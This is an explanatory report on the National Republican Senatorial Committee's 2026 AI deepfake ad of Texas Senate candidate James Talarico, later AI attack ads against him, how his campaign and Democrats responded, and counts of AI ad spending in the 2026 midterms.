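# Reactions to the Senate Republicans' AI deepfake of James Talarico

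## What the ad showed and how its makers defended it

On 11 March 2026 the National Republican Senatorial Committee (NRSC), the official campaign arm of Republicans in the US Senate, released an 85-second online ad about James Talarico, the Democratic nominee for the Senate in Texas. For more than a minute, a deepfake with Talarico's face and voice looks into the camera and reads aloud his old social media posts, which are real, and appears delighted with them. A deepfake is a realistic video, audio recording or image, made or altered with AI, that shows a person saying or doing something they did not say or do. Between the posts, the deepfake also speaks several lines that, as far as anyone knows, Talarico never said.

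Talarico's campaign, Democrats in Congress, the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen, political writers and ordinary viewers all responded to the ad. Much of what they said depends on small details, such as which words were Talarico's own and how visible the NRSC made the notice in the corner of the screen.

### The race in March 2026

Talarico was 36 and had served in the Texas House of Representatives since the 2018 election, when he won a district that Donald Trump had carried in 2016. Texas Public Radio's *Talarico defeats Crockett in Texas Democratic primary for U.S. Senate* (2026) describes him as a former San Antonio middle school teacher with a new Master of Divinity degree from a Presbyterian seminary in Austin. *Talarico defeats Crockett in heated primary* (Beaumont and Weissert, 2026) notes that he often referred to the Bible and held rallies in heavily Republican parts of the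 state. On 3 March he won the Democratic primary by 53% to 45% against Jasmine Crockett, a Dallas congresswoman known for her sharp attacks on Republicans.

He did not yet have an opponent. John Cornyn, the sitting Republican senator, and Ken Paxton, the state attorney general, had both fallen short of half the Republican vote and faced a runoff on 26 May. Senate Republican leaders backed Cornyn, and so did the NRSC. They worried, as Beaumont and Weissert reported, that Paxton's liabilities would make the seat expensive to defend; he had gone through an impeachment trial on corruption charges in 2023, which ended in acquittal. On paper the seat looked safe enough. No Democrat had won a statewide race in Texas for more than 30 years, and Trump had carried the state by almost 14 points in 2024. (Talarico went on to beat Paxton in November.)

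AI fakes were already common in this contest. In *Republicans release AI deepfake of James Talarico as phony videos proliferate*, CNN's Dale listed a Paxton ad in which a fake Cornyn dances happily with Crockett, and a Cornyn ad with phony clips of a third Republican candidate, Wesley Hunt, holding a Pomeranian. The Talarico ad stood out because the NRSC had never before shown a fake candidate talking so realistically for so long.

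The NRSC's press release called the posts "recently resurfaced", but Fox News had run a story about the most inflammatory of them in September 2025 that included a hostile comment from NRSC spokeswoman Joanna Rodriguez. After the primary, Republicans spread that post and others across social media, The Texas Tribune (2026) reported. The ad, released eight days after the vote, had a deepfake of Talarico perform them.

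### Five posts and six invented remarks

The fake Talarico wears a blazer and an open-collared shirt. Reuters' *AI deepfakes blur reality in 2026 US midterm campaigns* (2026) describes him beaming in front of a Texas flag as the video opens. A narrator introduces "a dramatic reading" of his "most memorable tweets". According to The Bulwark's *How to Counter the GOP's AI Psyops*, an opinion piece by a Democratic strategist, the text of each post covers the figure's mouth while he reads, and a deep, echoing voice repeats selected words. The piece also describes a scream after the last post, known online as "FAHH", which TikTok users add to clips of painful failures.

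The NRSC published a transcript with the ad, so it is easy to tell the real posts from the invented remarks. The table shows each post beside the lines the fake Talarico speaks around it, which the real Talarico is not known to have said. Dale dates the first four posts to 2021 and the last to 2013.

| Talarico's post | Invented remarks | Second voice |
|---|---|---|
| "Radicalized white men are the greatest domestic terrorist threat in our country" | Before it: "Oh I remember this one." After it: "So true, so true." | "White men" |
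| The Texas Capitol can be hostile to trans people; his office was the first there to put pronouns on its business cards, as a small gesture of welcome | Before it: "Oh I love this one too!" | None in the transcript, though The Bulwark reports an echo of "pronouns" |
| Christians kept using scripture to justify bullying trans children, and he told them that in his faith "God is non-binary" | Before it: "Oh this one is touching." | "#txlege", a hashtag for the Texas Legislature |
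| "There but for the grace of God go I": as a white man he was open to the same radicalization, but had the luck to learn about equality and inclusion when young | After it: "Should have been a preacher." | "White boy" |
| A video reminded him of being the only teenage boy at a 2004 women's march linked to Planned Parenthood, which provides abortions | Before it: "Oh and best for last!" | None |

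The six remarks make up 30 of the roughly 170 words the figure speaks. They carry most of the ad's attitude, though they are short and a defender could call them linking patter. The posts alone show what Talarico wrote in 2021 and, in one case, five years before he first won office. The invented remarks make him seem proud of all of it today, without reservation. The real Talarico was more guarded. After the primary, he told the New York Times, in remarks that The Texas Tribune quoted, that he still held the principles behind the statements but "probably would have said them differently". "Should have been a preacher" is a different sort of joke, since the Tribune describes him as an aspiring Presbyterian minister.

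The ad also left out the posts' context, which affected the first post most. Talarico wrote it after a gunman killed eight people at three spas in Atlanta on 16 March 2021. In the wording that Fox News quoted, the sentence about radicalized white men follows three short phrases about the victims of three mass shootings: Black Americans at a church, Mexican Americans at a store and Asian Americans at a spa. The ad omits those phrases. According to The Texas Tribune, Talarico's next post linked to a CNN article about a Homeland Security report from Trump's first term, which found that white supremacist extremists were the deadliest domestic terror threat.

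That description fits the Department of Homeland Security's *Homeland Threat Assessment* (2020) and CNN's story about it, which the Boston station WHDH carried, though he may have had a different document in mind. The department attributed 8 of the 16 lethal attacks by domestic violent extremists since 2018, and 39 of the 48 deaths, to white supremacists, though its count for 2020 was incomplete. Talarico's claim therefore had support from a government finding issued under a Republican administration. His wording was still looser than the department's, which referred to people with a particular ideology and didn't mention men. The word "radicalized" brings his claim closer to the department's, and the NRSC treated that word carelessly. The fake Talarico reads it aloud, but the second voice then repeats only "White men", and the committee's press release also omits it, saying that he called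 "white men" the greatest domestic terrorist threat.

The fourth post came from the same 2021 thread, where "the same radicalization" clearly means the path that leads young white men to racist violence. Talarico was arguing that online platforms push boys from jokes towards white nationalist propaganda, and that schools should teach diversity in response. The ad puts two posts about trans people between the two halves of this argument, so "the same radicalization" comes right after "God is non-binary" and a viewer couldn't tell what it refers to.

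The "God is non-binary" post recounts a speech that Talarico gave in the Texas House in 2021 against a bill that would have made pupils play on school sports teams matching their biological sex. Kornick (2026), in *Talarico confronted on past tweets accusing White people of spreading 'virus'*, quotes the sentence before that line: "God is both masculine and feminine and everything in between." The missing context softens this line less. Talarico later said he meant it to be provocative, and voters who dislike the line may well still dislike it in context.

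### The AI label

The NRSC did label the ad as AI-generated, and Dale timed how long the label appeared. Soon after the start, the words "AI GENERATED" appear in small text in the bottom right corner, above the NRSC's logo, for about three seconds. Once the fake Talarico is speaking, the label appears in the same corner in fainter, even smaller text for more than a minute. The slightly larger, darker version returns for the final five seconds.

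The label is therefore on screen for almost the whole ad. Some campaigns had disclosed less, and Cornyn's ad with the Pomeranian had no label. But the more legible version appears for only about eight of the 85 seconds, and the faint one is used while the figure talks. Reuters called the lettering easy to miss, and Hany Farid, a digital forensics specialist at the University of California, Berkeley, told CNN that he missed it on first viewing. Even a more legible "AI GENERATED" label would tell viewers only that the video is synthetic, not which sentences Talarico wrote and which the NRSC wrote for him.

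### "His own words"

The NRSC defended the ad in its press release, saying that it had used AI "to visualize Talarico reading his own words" and pointing out the ad's label. A source familiar with the committee's thinking told Dale that AI was a "consistently effective" way to highlight what opponents had said. The source said, "These are Talarico's real words," and added that "all we have done is visualize them for voters using a modern tool", within legal and ethical limits. Rodriguez, the NRSC's communications director, said that Democrats were "panicking after hearing James Talarico's own words".

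This defence has a fair amount of merit. Politicians have always had to answer for what they wrote, and few voters would scroll back to 2021 to find it. Nobody has seriously disputed that the posts are real. Common Dreams' *'This Should Be Illegal': Senate GOP Uses AI Deepfake to Attack Talarico* (2026), from a progressive news site with no sympathy for the NRSC, states that all of them were, as does Tuquero's *AI ads skewed Talarico's words and positions* (2026), written for the fact-checking site PolitiFact. The committee did not hide its method either, since its transcript assigns the lines to "AI Talarico". The legal claim is also plausible, because the Texas law against election deepfakes applies only in the 30 days before an election. Sarah Kreps, who directs the Tech Policy Institute at Cornell University, told CNN that campaigns seemed to be moving from covert use of such material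 towards open, labelled use, and she saw the Talarico ad as part of that shift.

The problem with "all we have done" is that the NRSC's own transcript contains six remarks that are in none of the posts. The defence does not account for these invented remarks, and when Dale asked about them, the source who had defended the ad had no comment. The NRSC could have argued instead that the ad was plain mockery and that everyone could hear "So true, so true" as a joke at Talarico's expense. The scream and the echoing voice would support that argument. The NRSC did not make it in its public statements, and doing so would have been awkward while it was also insisting that voters were hearing the candidate himself.

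The committee's accompanying statement also described his record loosely. Samantha Cantrell, a regional press secretary, said voters would reject his statements "advocating for open borders". None of the five posts in the ad mentions the border. According to The Texas Tribune, Talarico's campaign line was that the border should be like a front porch, with a welcome mat and a lock on the door.

Farid's objection would still apply if the NRSC had left out the six remarks, because he thinks that seeing a candidate read a post "lands differently" from seeing the post, and that even a reading of genuine text can deceive. He seems to be right, at least about this ad. A tweet has no facial expression, so whoever animates it has to choose one, and the NRSC chose a beaming smile for a post that Talarico wrote after a massacre.

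### The Schumer video

The NRSC had used the same technique and defence five months earlier, in a case where the defence fitted better. On 17 October 2025, during a long government shutdown, it posted a 30-second video in which a fake Chuck Schumer, the leader of the Senate Democrats, says "Every day gets better for us" and grins. Schumer had said those words to the politics site Punchbowl News, which published them only as text. NPR's *A GOP attack ad deepfakes Chuck Schumer with AI* (2025) quotes the rest of his remark, which explains that Democrats had expected health care to be the central issue and had prepared for it. He was talking about strategy, but the video makes him seem to gloat over the shutdown itself. Still, the transcript that the NRSC released shows the fake Schumer saying only that sentence, which he repeats once.

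"These are Chuck Schumer's own words," Rodriguez told NPR. The committee later defended the Talarico ad in nearly the same terms. Farid replied that the NRSC could have put the quotation over a photograph of Schumer, as campaigns often do. Susan Collins, a Republican senator who co-sponsored a bill against deceptive AI in political ads, was more lenient. She told NOTUS, a Washington news site, that she might accept the video if the NRSC had quoted Schumer accurately and labelled the use of AI, though she wanted to look at it further. The Schumer video could arguably meet those conditions, but the Talarico ad could not, because it added the line "Oh I love this one too!" to his quoted words.

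The committee was pleased with the result. Rodriguez boasted to NOTUS that "for $0" the video had taken a quotation seen by Punchbowl's "100,000+" subscribers to more than 1.7 million views. That comparison overstates the video's advantage, since a view on social media can be a glance and some viewers came to complain. Views also don't show that anyone thought worse of Schumer. But the video did attract far more attention than the NRSC's earlier AI ads. NOTUS reported that those had drawn only a few thousand views, while this one had almost 500,000 on X by the afternoon of its release.

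## How Talarico's campaign responded

The campaign's first published response to the ad was a statement that Talarico's press secretary, JT Ennis, gave to the Washington Examiner, a conservative outlet that had seen the video early. It appeared on 11 March in *Senate GOP uses James Talarico's words against him with deepfake attack ad* (2026). Ennis said that John Cornyn, Ken Paxton and "the billionaires who prop them up" were scared of Talarico. "While they lob stale attacks to mislead Texans," he said, the campaign was uniting the state to win in November. His published remarks did not mention AI.

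Calling the attack "stale" was fair, since Fox News had covered the most inflammatory post six months earlier, but it left open whether the attack was true.

Ennis soon replaced the first half of that sentence and kept the second. In a text message to Dale at CNN, he said the Republicans were "making deepfake AI videos to mislead Texans", and Reuters printed almost the same line on 28 March. The change may not mean much, since both articles were about deepfakes and spokesmen fit their answers to the reporter's subject.

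Neither version explained what was misleading about the video. The six invented remarks would have been a good answer, but Ennis never mentions them in his quoted statements. His "they" also referred to Cornyn and Paxton, whose campaigns had put out AI ads during the primary, but this ad came from the NRSC.

The campaign said even less about the old posts themselves. When The Texas Tribune was preparing a long article about them, the campaign declined an interview, would not answer questions and pointed the paper to Talarico's victory speech from the week before, in which he predicted that his opponents would "throw everything they have at us". Talarico himself said more. In February he had told the Tribune that anyone troubled by "God is nonbinary" should "take it up with the Apostle Paul", who wrote that in Christ there is neither male nor female. In the New York Times interview, he conceded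 that he would probably have phrased things differently, but he listed "that trans people deserve dignity and equality" among the principles he still held. He also answered the ad with an "I approve this message" post of his own.

Talarico stood by the substance of the posts, while his spokesman dismissed the ad. These positions are compatible, but a voter would have had to read several outlets to learn both.

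### Condemn the ad or ignore it

The campaign had reasons to keep its answer short. *The Era of Deepfakes Is Giving Democrats Heartache* (Egan and Stein, 2026), a report for The Bulwark, describes the choice it faced over a later AI ad. The campaign could condemn the ad forcefully, or even threaten to sue, and risk a "Streisand effect", in which trying to suppress something draws more attention to it. Or it could stay quiet and trust that voters would miss the ad or laugh it off, but then the attack might spread unchallenged.

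According to Dale, the NRSC saw little downside in deepfakes because outraged viewers and news stories bring more attention to an ad and its message. By that logic, an angry press conference about the March video would have put "God is non-binary" on television again. Zelly Martin, who teaches communication at the University of Tampa, told Tuquero that candidates would have to spend more time answering false stories when they should be getting their own message out.

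The risk of staying silent about the ad depends on who sees it and where. People who read about a deepfake in a news article know from the headline that it is fake, but people who scroll past the ad on a phone may not notice the AI label and will probably never see a statement from the campaign.

Ennis's one-liners were a compromise between the two options. A quotation in an article that CNN or Reuters was going to publish anyway gives the ad almost no extra audience, but it also does almost nothing for people who saw only the ad. This was a sensible way to limit damage among reporters and their readers, which may have been all the campaign wanted in March, with the election almost eight months off and no Republican nominee yet.

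Spokespeople for two other Democrats, Senator Jon Ossoff of Georgia and Governor Abigail Spanberger of Virginia, declined to comment when Reuters asked about deepfakes of them. In the Ossoff video, he appears to say that he has only seen a farm on Instagram. Days after it ran, however, his campaign told the Atlanta Journal-Constitution that it would commit to not using deepfakes that invent an opponent's words or actions to mislead voters. This addressed the technique without repeating the attack, and Talarico's campaign eventually took a similar approach.

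### The ads of the summer

Paxton won the Republican runoff on 26 May. The next day, The Texas Tribune (2026) covered his first general-election ad, which called Talarico "radical" and "too low-T for Texas". The Club for Growth, a wealthy conservative group, strung together moments from Talarico's past under the label "crazy person". In CBS News' *Talarico says Paxton is "clipping my cringey comments"*, Talarico went further than he had in March, conceding that some of his statements in debates over transgender policy had "missed the mark" and accusing Paxton of using them "to distract from his career of corruption".

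Talarico's concession that some of his remarks were cringey bears on the NRSC's case, because the committee had argued all along that the damage came from what he wrote. He complained about selective clipping, which doesn't require AI. But by then many groups had been attacking him for months, and nothing ties his change of tone to the March deepfake in particular.

In June, Citizens for Sanity posted six ads with AI-generated content mocking Talarico. Egan and Stein call the group a Trump-aligned super PAC, while Tuquero calls it a conservative nonprofit. In the best-known ad, a deepfake of Talarico dressed like Julie Andrews in *The Sound of Music* sings to the tune of "My Favorite Things" about "changing the gender of all your offspring". The lyric misstates his position, since he said in an interview on 8 June that he opposed gender reassignment surgery for minors. The ad drew on a much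 milder remark from 2023, when he was asked what he loved besides family and friends and named the trans children who had come to the State Capitol the day before to speak up for themselves.

Another of the six shows him rolling out a mat that reads "Everybody is welcome" at the border fence while armed, tattooed men cheer. In his actual remark about the border, Talarico also mentioned a lock on the door.

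Egan and Stein reported that the group was spending a six-figure sum on the musical ad and was open about it. Tuquero found that the AI ads had drawn about 1.4 million impressions on Facebook. Impressions count appearances on a screen, so fewer people than that saw the ads, but enough did to make silence riskier than before. When Tuquero asked for a response, Ennis gave a fuller one than in March. He said Paxton and "special interests in DC" could not rely on facts and so were "distorting James Talarico's likeness with AI to fuel their misleading attacks". The use of AI was now part of the accusation, but Ennis still did not identify or correct any false line.

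The August ad had the least basis in anything Talarico had said or done. The American Principles Project, a conservative group, remade Lyndon Johnson's 1964 "Daisy" commercial, which cut from a girl picking petals to a nuclear explosion. In the new version, according to Raw Story's *'Jail time' calls surge as 'insane' right-wing AI attack ad airs* (2026), the girl ends up in a hospital bed with an oxygen mask, and a doctor who turns out to be a deepfake of Talarico tells her to "keep counting". A narrator says a "trans industry" preys on confused children.

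Talarico has never been a surgeon, and he had come out against such operations on minors two months earlier. *GOP super PAC quietly launches outlandish smear against Talarico* (Legum, 2026) reports that by 1 October he publicly supported a national ban on them. The scene's one true element is that he had long defended trans people's rights. In March, the NRSC could at least argue that its deepfake was mostly reading real posts, but there was no post for this scene to "visualize".

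### Paxton's own deepfake

Until September, these ads came from party committees and outside groups. Then two Republican candidates released deepfakes of Talarico within days of each other. Over the Labor Day weekend, Lieutenant Governor Dan Patrick posted an ad that mocked several Democrats at college football games. The San Antonio Current reports that the ad's fake Talarico eats tofu at a Texas A&M game and asks why the "12th Man", the university's name for its fans, has to be so gendered.

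Paxton's ad, "King James", was the more serious attack. He timed it to the Republican Midterm Convention in Dallas and appears at the end to say he approved the message. *How Political Ads Became More Bizarre Than Ever* (Rahmanan, 2026) describes the fake Talarico sitting at a desk, rewriting the Book of Genesis and illustrating it with a portrait of himself in a crown. The fake Talarico begins, "In the beginning, God was nonbinary," then says that God created six genders and calls himself "a Christian who hates Christianity".

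True and false are harder to separate here than in the surgeon ad, because Paxton's campaign used pieces of real remarks to build a monologue that Talarico never delivered as a whole. Talarico did say in 2021 that God is nonbinary. He did once call himself a Christian who hates Christianity, but The Advocate's *Ken Paxton's new anti-trans attack on James Talarico is literally fake* (2026) points out that the ad drops his explanation that he kept returning to the faith because he found the teachings of Jesus more radical than any political philosophy. The ad altered the "six genders" line. To make a point about intersex children in a 2021 committee debate, Talarico had said that science recognizes six biological *sexes* and then listed the chromosomal variations he meant.

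Journalists described the ad's fault differently. Gore (2026), in *Paxton's AI-Heavy Ad Leaves Out Context of Talarico Remarks About Christianity* for FactCheck.org, treated the lines as Talarico's own statements and objected to the missing context. Walker (2026), in *AI is making it harder to trust your own eyes this election*, reported that the ad had also changed some of Talarico's wording.

This time the campaign answered at once, and Talarico joined in. Ennis told the San Antonio Current that Paxton and his backers were using deepfakes "to literally put words in James' mouth". Talarico made the same charge in CBS News' *James Talarico says Ken Paxton is "lying to the people of Texas"* (2026), published on 9 September. He also promised not to use AI in his political advertising, saying "every ad that we put out is made by human beings." But the campaign did not reply to The Advocate,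 an LGBTQ magazine.

Talarico's "words in my mouth" complaint is accurate about the six genders and about the sermon as a performance, but less accurate about "God is nonbinary". A voter who heard only the complaint might conclude that Paxton had made up everything. Nate Persily, who co-directs Stanford Law School's AI initiative, told Walker that he worried less about people being duped than about bad actors dismissing something real as a deepfake. Researchers call the benefit of doing so the liar's dividend. Talarico's complaint isn't really an example of this, because the video was a deepfake and he had acknowledged his old remarks on the same network in May. Still, the complaint would have been more exact if he had said which words were his.

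### "Made by humans"

On 2 October Raw America (2026), a partisan outlet, shared a video in which Talarico uses the promise to attack Paxton over the deepfakes, and urged its readers to spread it. "I don't have to use AI," he says, because the truth about his opponent is "bad enough". Vikki Goodwin, Patrick's Democratic opponent, had similarly told the San Antonio Current in September that she saw no need for negative AI ads because so much was already known about Patrick.

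Ten days later, Talarico (2026) posted an ad on Substack that accused Paxton of "selling off Texas" to data centers. He said they bankroll Paxton and get tax breaks while residents pay the bill. Data centers house the computers that run AI, and they had become contentious in Texas, as elsewhere. The post ended with a line in brackets: "This ad was made by humans — not AI." That line let Talarico link his opponent's fake videos to a complaint about water and electricity bills. He had already criticized Paxton in August over a data-center plan. *James Talarico calls out Ken Paxton for data center plan* (Karlis, 2026) reported that Paxton had presented the plan in a graphic that X tagged as AI-generated.

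It also avoided much of the dilemma that Egan and Stein describe. Viewers who have seen the deepfakes will understand the line as a rebuke, but it doesn't bring up trans children or the Book of Genesis with those who haven't. The ad is mainly about Paxton's donors, so the rebuke doesn't take time away from anything else the campaign wanted to say.

The pledge was broader and vaguer than Ossoff's. Ossoff's campaign had ruled out one deceptive use of AI, while Talarico said that humans made every ad. Outsiders can hardly check that claim, and it is unclear whether using an AI tool to clean up the sound, for example, would break the pledge. The pledge did set him apart from Republicans. Political Wire's *The AI Attack-Ad Nightmare Is Coming True* (2026) cites a count by the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks campaign advertising, of $137 million spent on 220 AI-generated ads up to 11 October,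 mostly by Republicans. Not all Democrats avoided AI, though. Gavin Newsom, the governor of California, had posted AI videos of Trump, and Jasmine Crockett's primary campaign would not give reporters in Texas a direct answer about whether AI had produced the huge crowd in one of its ads.

The campaign most likely changed its response after March because it came to see the deepfakes as something it could use against Paxton, not only as a problem to contain. Sarah Kreps of Cornell, who in March had expected such ads to become routine, told Walker why that might work. Left and right both distrust AI, she said, and Paxton was risking an association with the backlash for no good reason: "He'd probably be better served just letting the quotes speak for themselves." This was an informed guess, as she had no measurements of how voters reacted to the ad.

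Other things had changed too. The March deepfake came from a Washington committee that few voters could name, and Talarico had no opponent yet. By September he was running against Paxton, who had put his own name to a deepfake, so criticizing the ad also meant criticizing Paxton's honesty, which Talarico was already doing. Talarico's advertising had also become more negative. Birenbaum, the Tribune's Washington correspondent, notes that he ran only positive and biographical television ads in the primary, but he and Paxton both had attack ads out by 27 May, long before the line about humans and AI. Since his campaign was already on the offensive, it would probably have criticized Paxton's videos whether or not it thought AI was a winning issue.

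The campaign's choice of tactics is weak evidence of whether the counterattack changed any votes, since campaigns often repeat lines that have no effect. Its effect can't be judged from the race as a whole either, because too much else was influencing voters. Legum counted $37 million spent on attacks over trans issues alone between 6 September and the start of October, most of it on broadcast ads from a super PAC created by Senate Republican leaders, and Paxton brought years of scandal to the race. Isolating the effect of "made by humans" would have required showing one group of Texans the deepfake with Talarico's answer and a similar group the deepfake alone.

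## How Democrats in Congress and the party responded

Andy Kim, a Democratic senator from New Jersey, responded to the ad on X. "These deepfakes are dangerous and wrong," he wrote, asking for protections "not just for politics, but for all Americans that could be targeted." Dale's CNN article about the ad includes no other reaction from an elected Democrat.

Kim asked for more than a rule about campaign ads. Talarico had a press secretary, and CNN reported that the video was fake. A teacher or shopkeeper who is deepfaked usually has no such help. The broader request also meant other Democrats didn't have to take a position on "God is non-binary". But the quoted post doesn't mention the six invented remarks, which are the best evidence against the ad. A Republican could agree with the whole post and still maintain that the NRSC had only animated real posts.

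Few other elected Democrats seem to have commented publicly in March. Neither Reuters nor The Texas Tribune quoted one criticizing the ad that month, though some may have posted about it without reporters noticing. This is hard to reconcile with the NRSC's claim that Democrats were "panicking". Several Democratic senators had discussed AI ads with NOTUS the previous October, after the Schumer video. Schumer's office did not respond to a request for comment, according to an NPR story carried by the public radio station WBAA (2025). The Senate Democrats' campaign committee did not reply when NOTUS asked whether it would use AI itself.

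Matt Angle, a Democratic strategist in Texas, told the Texas Tribune that the Republicans' behaviour was "entirely predictable" but "more panicky" than in earlier campaigns. He was talking about all the attacks after the primary, and his quoted remarks don't mention AI or the deepfake. He argued that Texas Republicans needed a constant culture war to keep the election from being about insurance premiums, utility bills and low wages.

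"Predictable" was right, since the posts were already known. "Panicky" is harder to support. The NRSC's haste could be a sign of worry, but parties also routinely try to define a new opponent before he can introduce himself. Angle's expectation of a culture war proved accurate in Texas, where groups later spent tens of millions of dollars attacking Talarico over trans issues.

### Prohibit, imitate or abstain

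Senate Democrats had discussed what to do about deepfakes well before the Talarico ad. NOTUS interviewed several of them in October 2025, the week after the NRSC posted its deepfake of Chuck Schumer. Their answers therefore concern a video in which the only spoken words were a real quotation. They raised the options of outlawing such ads, making their own, or refusing to make them.

Ruben Gallego of Arizona supported making deepfakes. "If they fuck around, we got to fuck around too," he told NOTUS, and he said Democrats should "absolutely" use AI if their opponents did. That position is compatible with voting to ban deepfakes for everyone. He was presumably worried that Democrats would give up a cheap and effective tool while Republicans kept it.

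Elizabeth Warren of Massachusetts disagreed. "AI should not be used to put words in anyone's mouth," she said, a rule that would protect Republicans too. She was asked about the Schumer video, though strictly the rule fits the Talarico ad better. Her other objection, that AI was "creating something that does not exist", does apply to the Schumer footage, including the grin.

Kim agreed with Warren. He told NOTUS that AI in political ads could lead politics "down a dark path", and that people needed to be "very strong and clear from the outset" that such attacks were wrong. His objection therefore predated the Talarico deepfake, which he criticized in a March post five months later.

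Amy Klobuchar of Minnesota, the target of a viral deepfake earlier in 2025, leaned towards legislation and had introduced a bipartisan bill against deceptive AI in political ads. She was more cautious than Kim or Warren because the US Constitution protects parody, but she said the law should "at the very least" require a label on altered videos. Both of the NRSC's videos already had one, in small letters.

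Much of the disagreement between Gallego and Warren depends on whether deepfakes win votes. If they do, a party that refuses to make them may lose close races to one that makes them. If voters resent them, copying the NRSC would be a mistake even by Gallego's reasoning, and Democrats would lose a good line of attack. Neither senator had much evidence in October 2025, when the NRSC could cite only view counts. Warren also thought putting words in an opponent's mouth would be wrong even if it worked.

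### What Democratic campaigns did

Jon Ossoff's campaign in Georgia made the clearest commitment. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution asked whether the campaign would rule out deepfakes that "misattribute or fabricate" what an opponent said or did in order "to mislead voters", and the campaign said "yes", according to Reuters.

This is a fairly narrow promise. It leaves Ossoff free to use AI for scenery or for footage of himself, and the phrase "to mislead voters" leaves room for an obvious joke about an opponent. It would rule out a realistic fake of an opponent saying "So true, so true". The promise also binds only his own campaign, so a friendly outside group could still make such an ad. Outside groups paid for about 48% of the advertising in Georgia's Senate race and 77% in Texas in the two weeks to 11 October, according to the Wesleyan Media Project's *GOP Lead in Senate Spending Narrows*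 (2026). Those figures include groups on both sides.

The National Democratic Training Committee, which trains Democratic candidates and their staff, also advised against deepfaking opponents. Its advice is not binding, but it reaches many more campaigns than Ossoff's pledge does, including small ones with no communications director. Reuters found in late March that the Democrats' national campaign committees had not tried to copy the NRSC's deepfakes.

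Some prominent Democrats also used AI. Reuters called Gavin Newsom, a possible presidential candidate in 2028, the most notable of them. One of his videos shows Trump and senior officials crying in handcuffs. It is a deepfake because it shows real people doing something they did not do, and it breaks Warren's rule in spirit. But Dale judged that much of Newsom's AI content was clearly fake and satirical. A viewer who saw the president crying in handcuffs would also expect to find the story on every news channel. The Talarico video shows a candidate reading his own posts to a camera, which is ordinary enough that nothing in the scene suggests it is fake.

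Jasmine Crockett's case is in one way more troubling. Axios' *An explosion of AI deepfakes is redefining American elections*, published in June, states flatly that she used AI to inflate the crowd in one of her ads. Her campaign had earlier declined to say directly whether she had. The ad faked no one's words, but a crowd is evidence of support, and viewers can't tell by looking that part of it is fake. Crockett also posted an AI video of herself, Trump and others as babies, which could hardly mislead anyone.

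The same article describes an ad by Harry Dunn, a Democrat running for Congress in Maryland. It briefly shows AI-generated men in suits labelled "Crypto" and "AIPAC", the pro-Israel lobbying group, throwing golden basketballs at a carnival game. The shot is a political cartoon, whereas the NRSC's deepfake in March differed from all these examples by having a lifelike opponent speak invented lines in a believable setting.

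### Did both parties adopt the tactic?

Sarah Kreps, the Cornell professor who saw the Talarico ad as part of a shift towards open use of AI, told Dale that synthetic media was "likely to become a routine campaign tool". Dale reported this as a forecast for both parties. Kreps argued that once one campaign shows that a tactic is possible, "others adopt it rather than risk a perceived disadvantage." Gallego had made much the same argument.

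The best test of the prediction is the Wesleyan Media Project's running count of AI ads. The project published its first figures in May, in *Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion*, and a much larger count in September, in *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026). Greenwood's *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads* (2026) gives the October results.

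| Count published | AI ads found | Estimated spending | Republican share of ads | Democratic share of ads | Ads with an AI label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2026 | 33 | about $20 million | 70% | 18% | 48% |
| 4 September 2026 | 164 | just under $80 million | 80% | 11% | 31% |
| 15 October 2026 (ads through 11 October) | 220 | more than $137 million | 81% | 12% | 27% |

The researchers had found less than $50,000 of such spending in the whole 2024 campaign, so Kreps was right that AI ads would become routine, but she was much less right that this would happen in both parties. Based on the percentages, Democratic sponsors went from about 6 ads in May to about 26 in October, while Republican sponsors went from about 23 to about 178. Democrats did adopt AI, but the gap grew. The gap in spending was even wider, with Republicans accounting for 88% of the total through 11 October, according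 to *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (Rogelberg, 2026).

Republicans were also buying more advertising overall, but that explains only part of the difference. In Senate races between 28 September and 11 October, the Wesleyan researchers counted $267 million of advertising for Republicans and $196 million for Democrats. The Republican share was therefore about 58%, far below the 88% for AI ads. The comparison is rough because the first figure covers two weeks of Senate races, while the second covers a whole cycle of AI ads for all kinds of offices.

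These figures depend on how the researchers identified AI ads. They followed news reports about such ads, searched for ads with an AI label, and had staff flag deepfakes and other AI visuals in the advertising they already track. The team then confirmed the flagged ads. They took each ad's spending estimate from AdImpact, which monitors political advertising.

The researchers call their $137 million total for AI in political advertising an undercount. No federal rule requires an AI label, Greenwood notes that only 30 states require some kind of disclaimer, and a good AI-generated street scene with no label can easily pass for stock footage. The total would be too high as a figure for deepfakes, because it covers any ad made partly with AI. Rogelberg's examples range from a stock-footage handshake to a candidate's likeness.

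The undercount could affect the two parties differently. The researchers find ads partly through news reports, and an ad that fakes an opponent makes news. If Democrats mostly used AI for backgrounds and crowds, more of their ads would go unnoticed. Newsom's videos may not count at all, since he posted them on social media and the project tracks advertising. The White House's many AI posts would be excluded for the same reason. But the gap is too large for the undercount to explain. Democrats would need roughly 150 undetected AI ads to match the Republican number, even if Republicans had none. Greenwood reports similar evidence from a survey by the American Association of Political Consultants, which doesn't depend on spotting AI in ads: more Republican than Democratic professionals said they used AI daily.

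The counts give less support to Kreps's other observation, that campaigns were moving towards open, labelled use of AI. The share of AI ads with a label fell from 48% in May to 27% in October, though some of that fall may come from the researchers getting better at finding unlabelled ads. The Talarico ad had a faint "AI GENERATED" label, while most AI ads had none by the autumn.

### Why the tactic stayed mostly Republican

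Kreps's account of competition does describe what happened inside the Republican Party, where rival sides quickly copied each other's tactics. After Paxton's primary campaign showed a fake Cornyn dancing with Crockett, Cornyn's campaign answered with an AI-generated Paxton driving a convertible alongside "Mistress #1" and "Mistress #2", Reuters reported. In a Republican House primary in Kentucky, according to Axios, one ad showed a fake Thomas Massie, the sitting congressman, holding hands with two left-wing Democrats, and pro-Massie ads showed his challenger abandoning Trump in a foxhole. Democrats faced similar provocation from the NRSC but mostly didn't respond with deepfakes of their own.

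Travis Ridout, who co-directs the Wesleyan project, told Rogelberg that the difference lay in the parties' voters. He said campaigns adopt new technology slowly because they worry about how their supporters will react, and Republican voters were more likely to accept AI ads because Trump and other party leaders had championed the industry. This is plausible, but Republican enthusiasm for AI has limits. Rogelberg cites a Gallup poll in which 63% of Republicans opposed building a data center in their area, compared with 75% of Democrats, though people may oppose a data center because of noise without disliking AI ads.

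The White House's example may matter as much as voters' tolerance. Axios' *GOP campaigns go all-in on AI* (2026) reported in April that the White House's digital team was setting the tone with AI posts that praised Trump and mocked his critics. Republican operatives were also using AI behind the scenes. Some used MiroFish, a program that forecasts public opinion with simulated people, to predict how events such as the end of the Iran war might affect voters.

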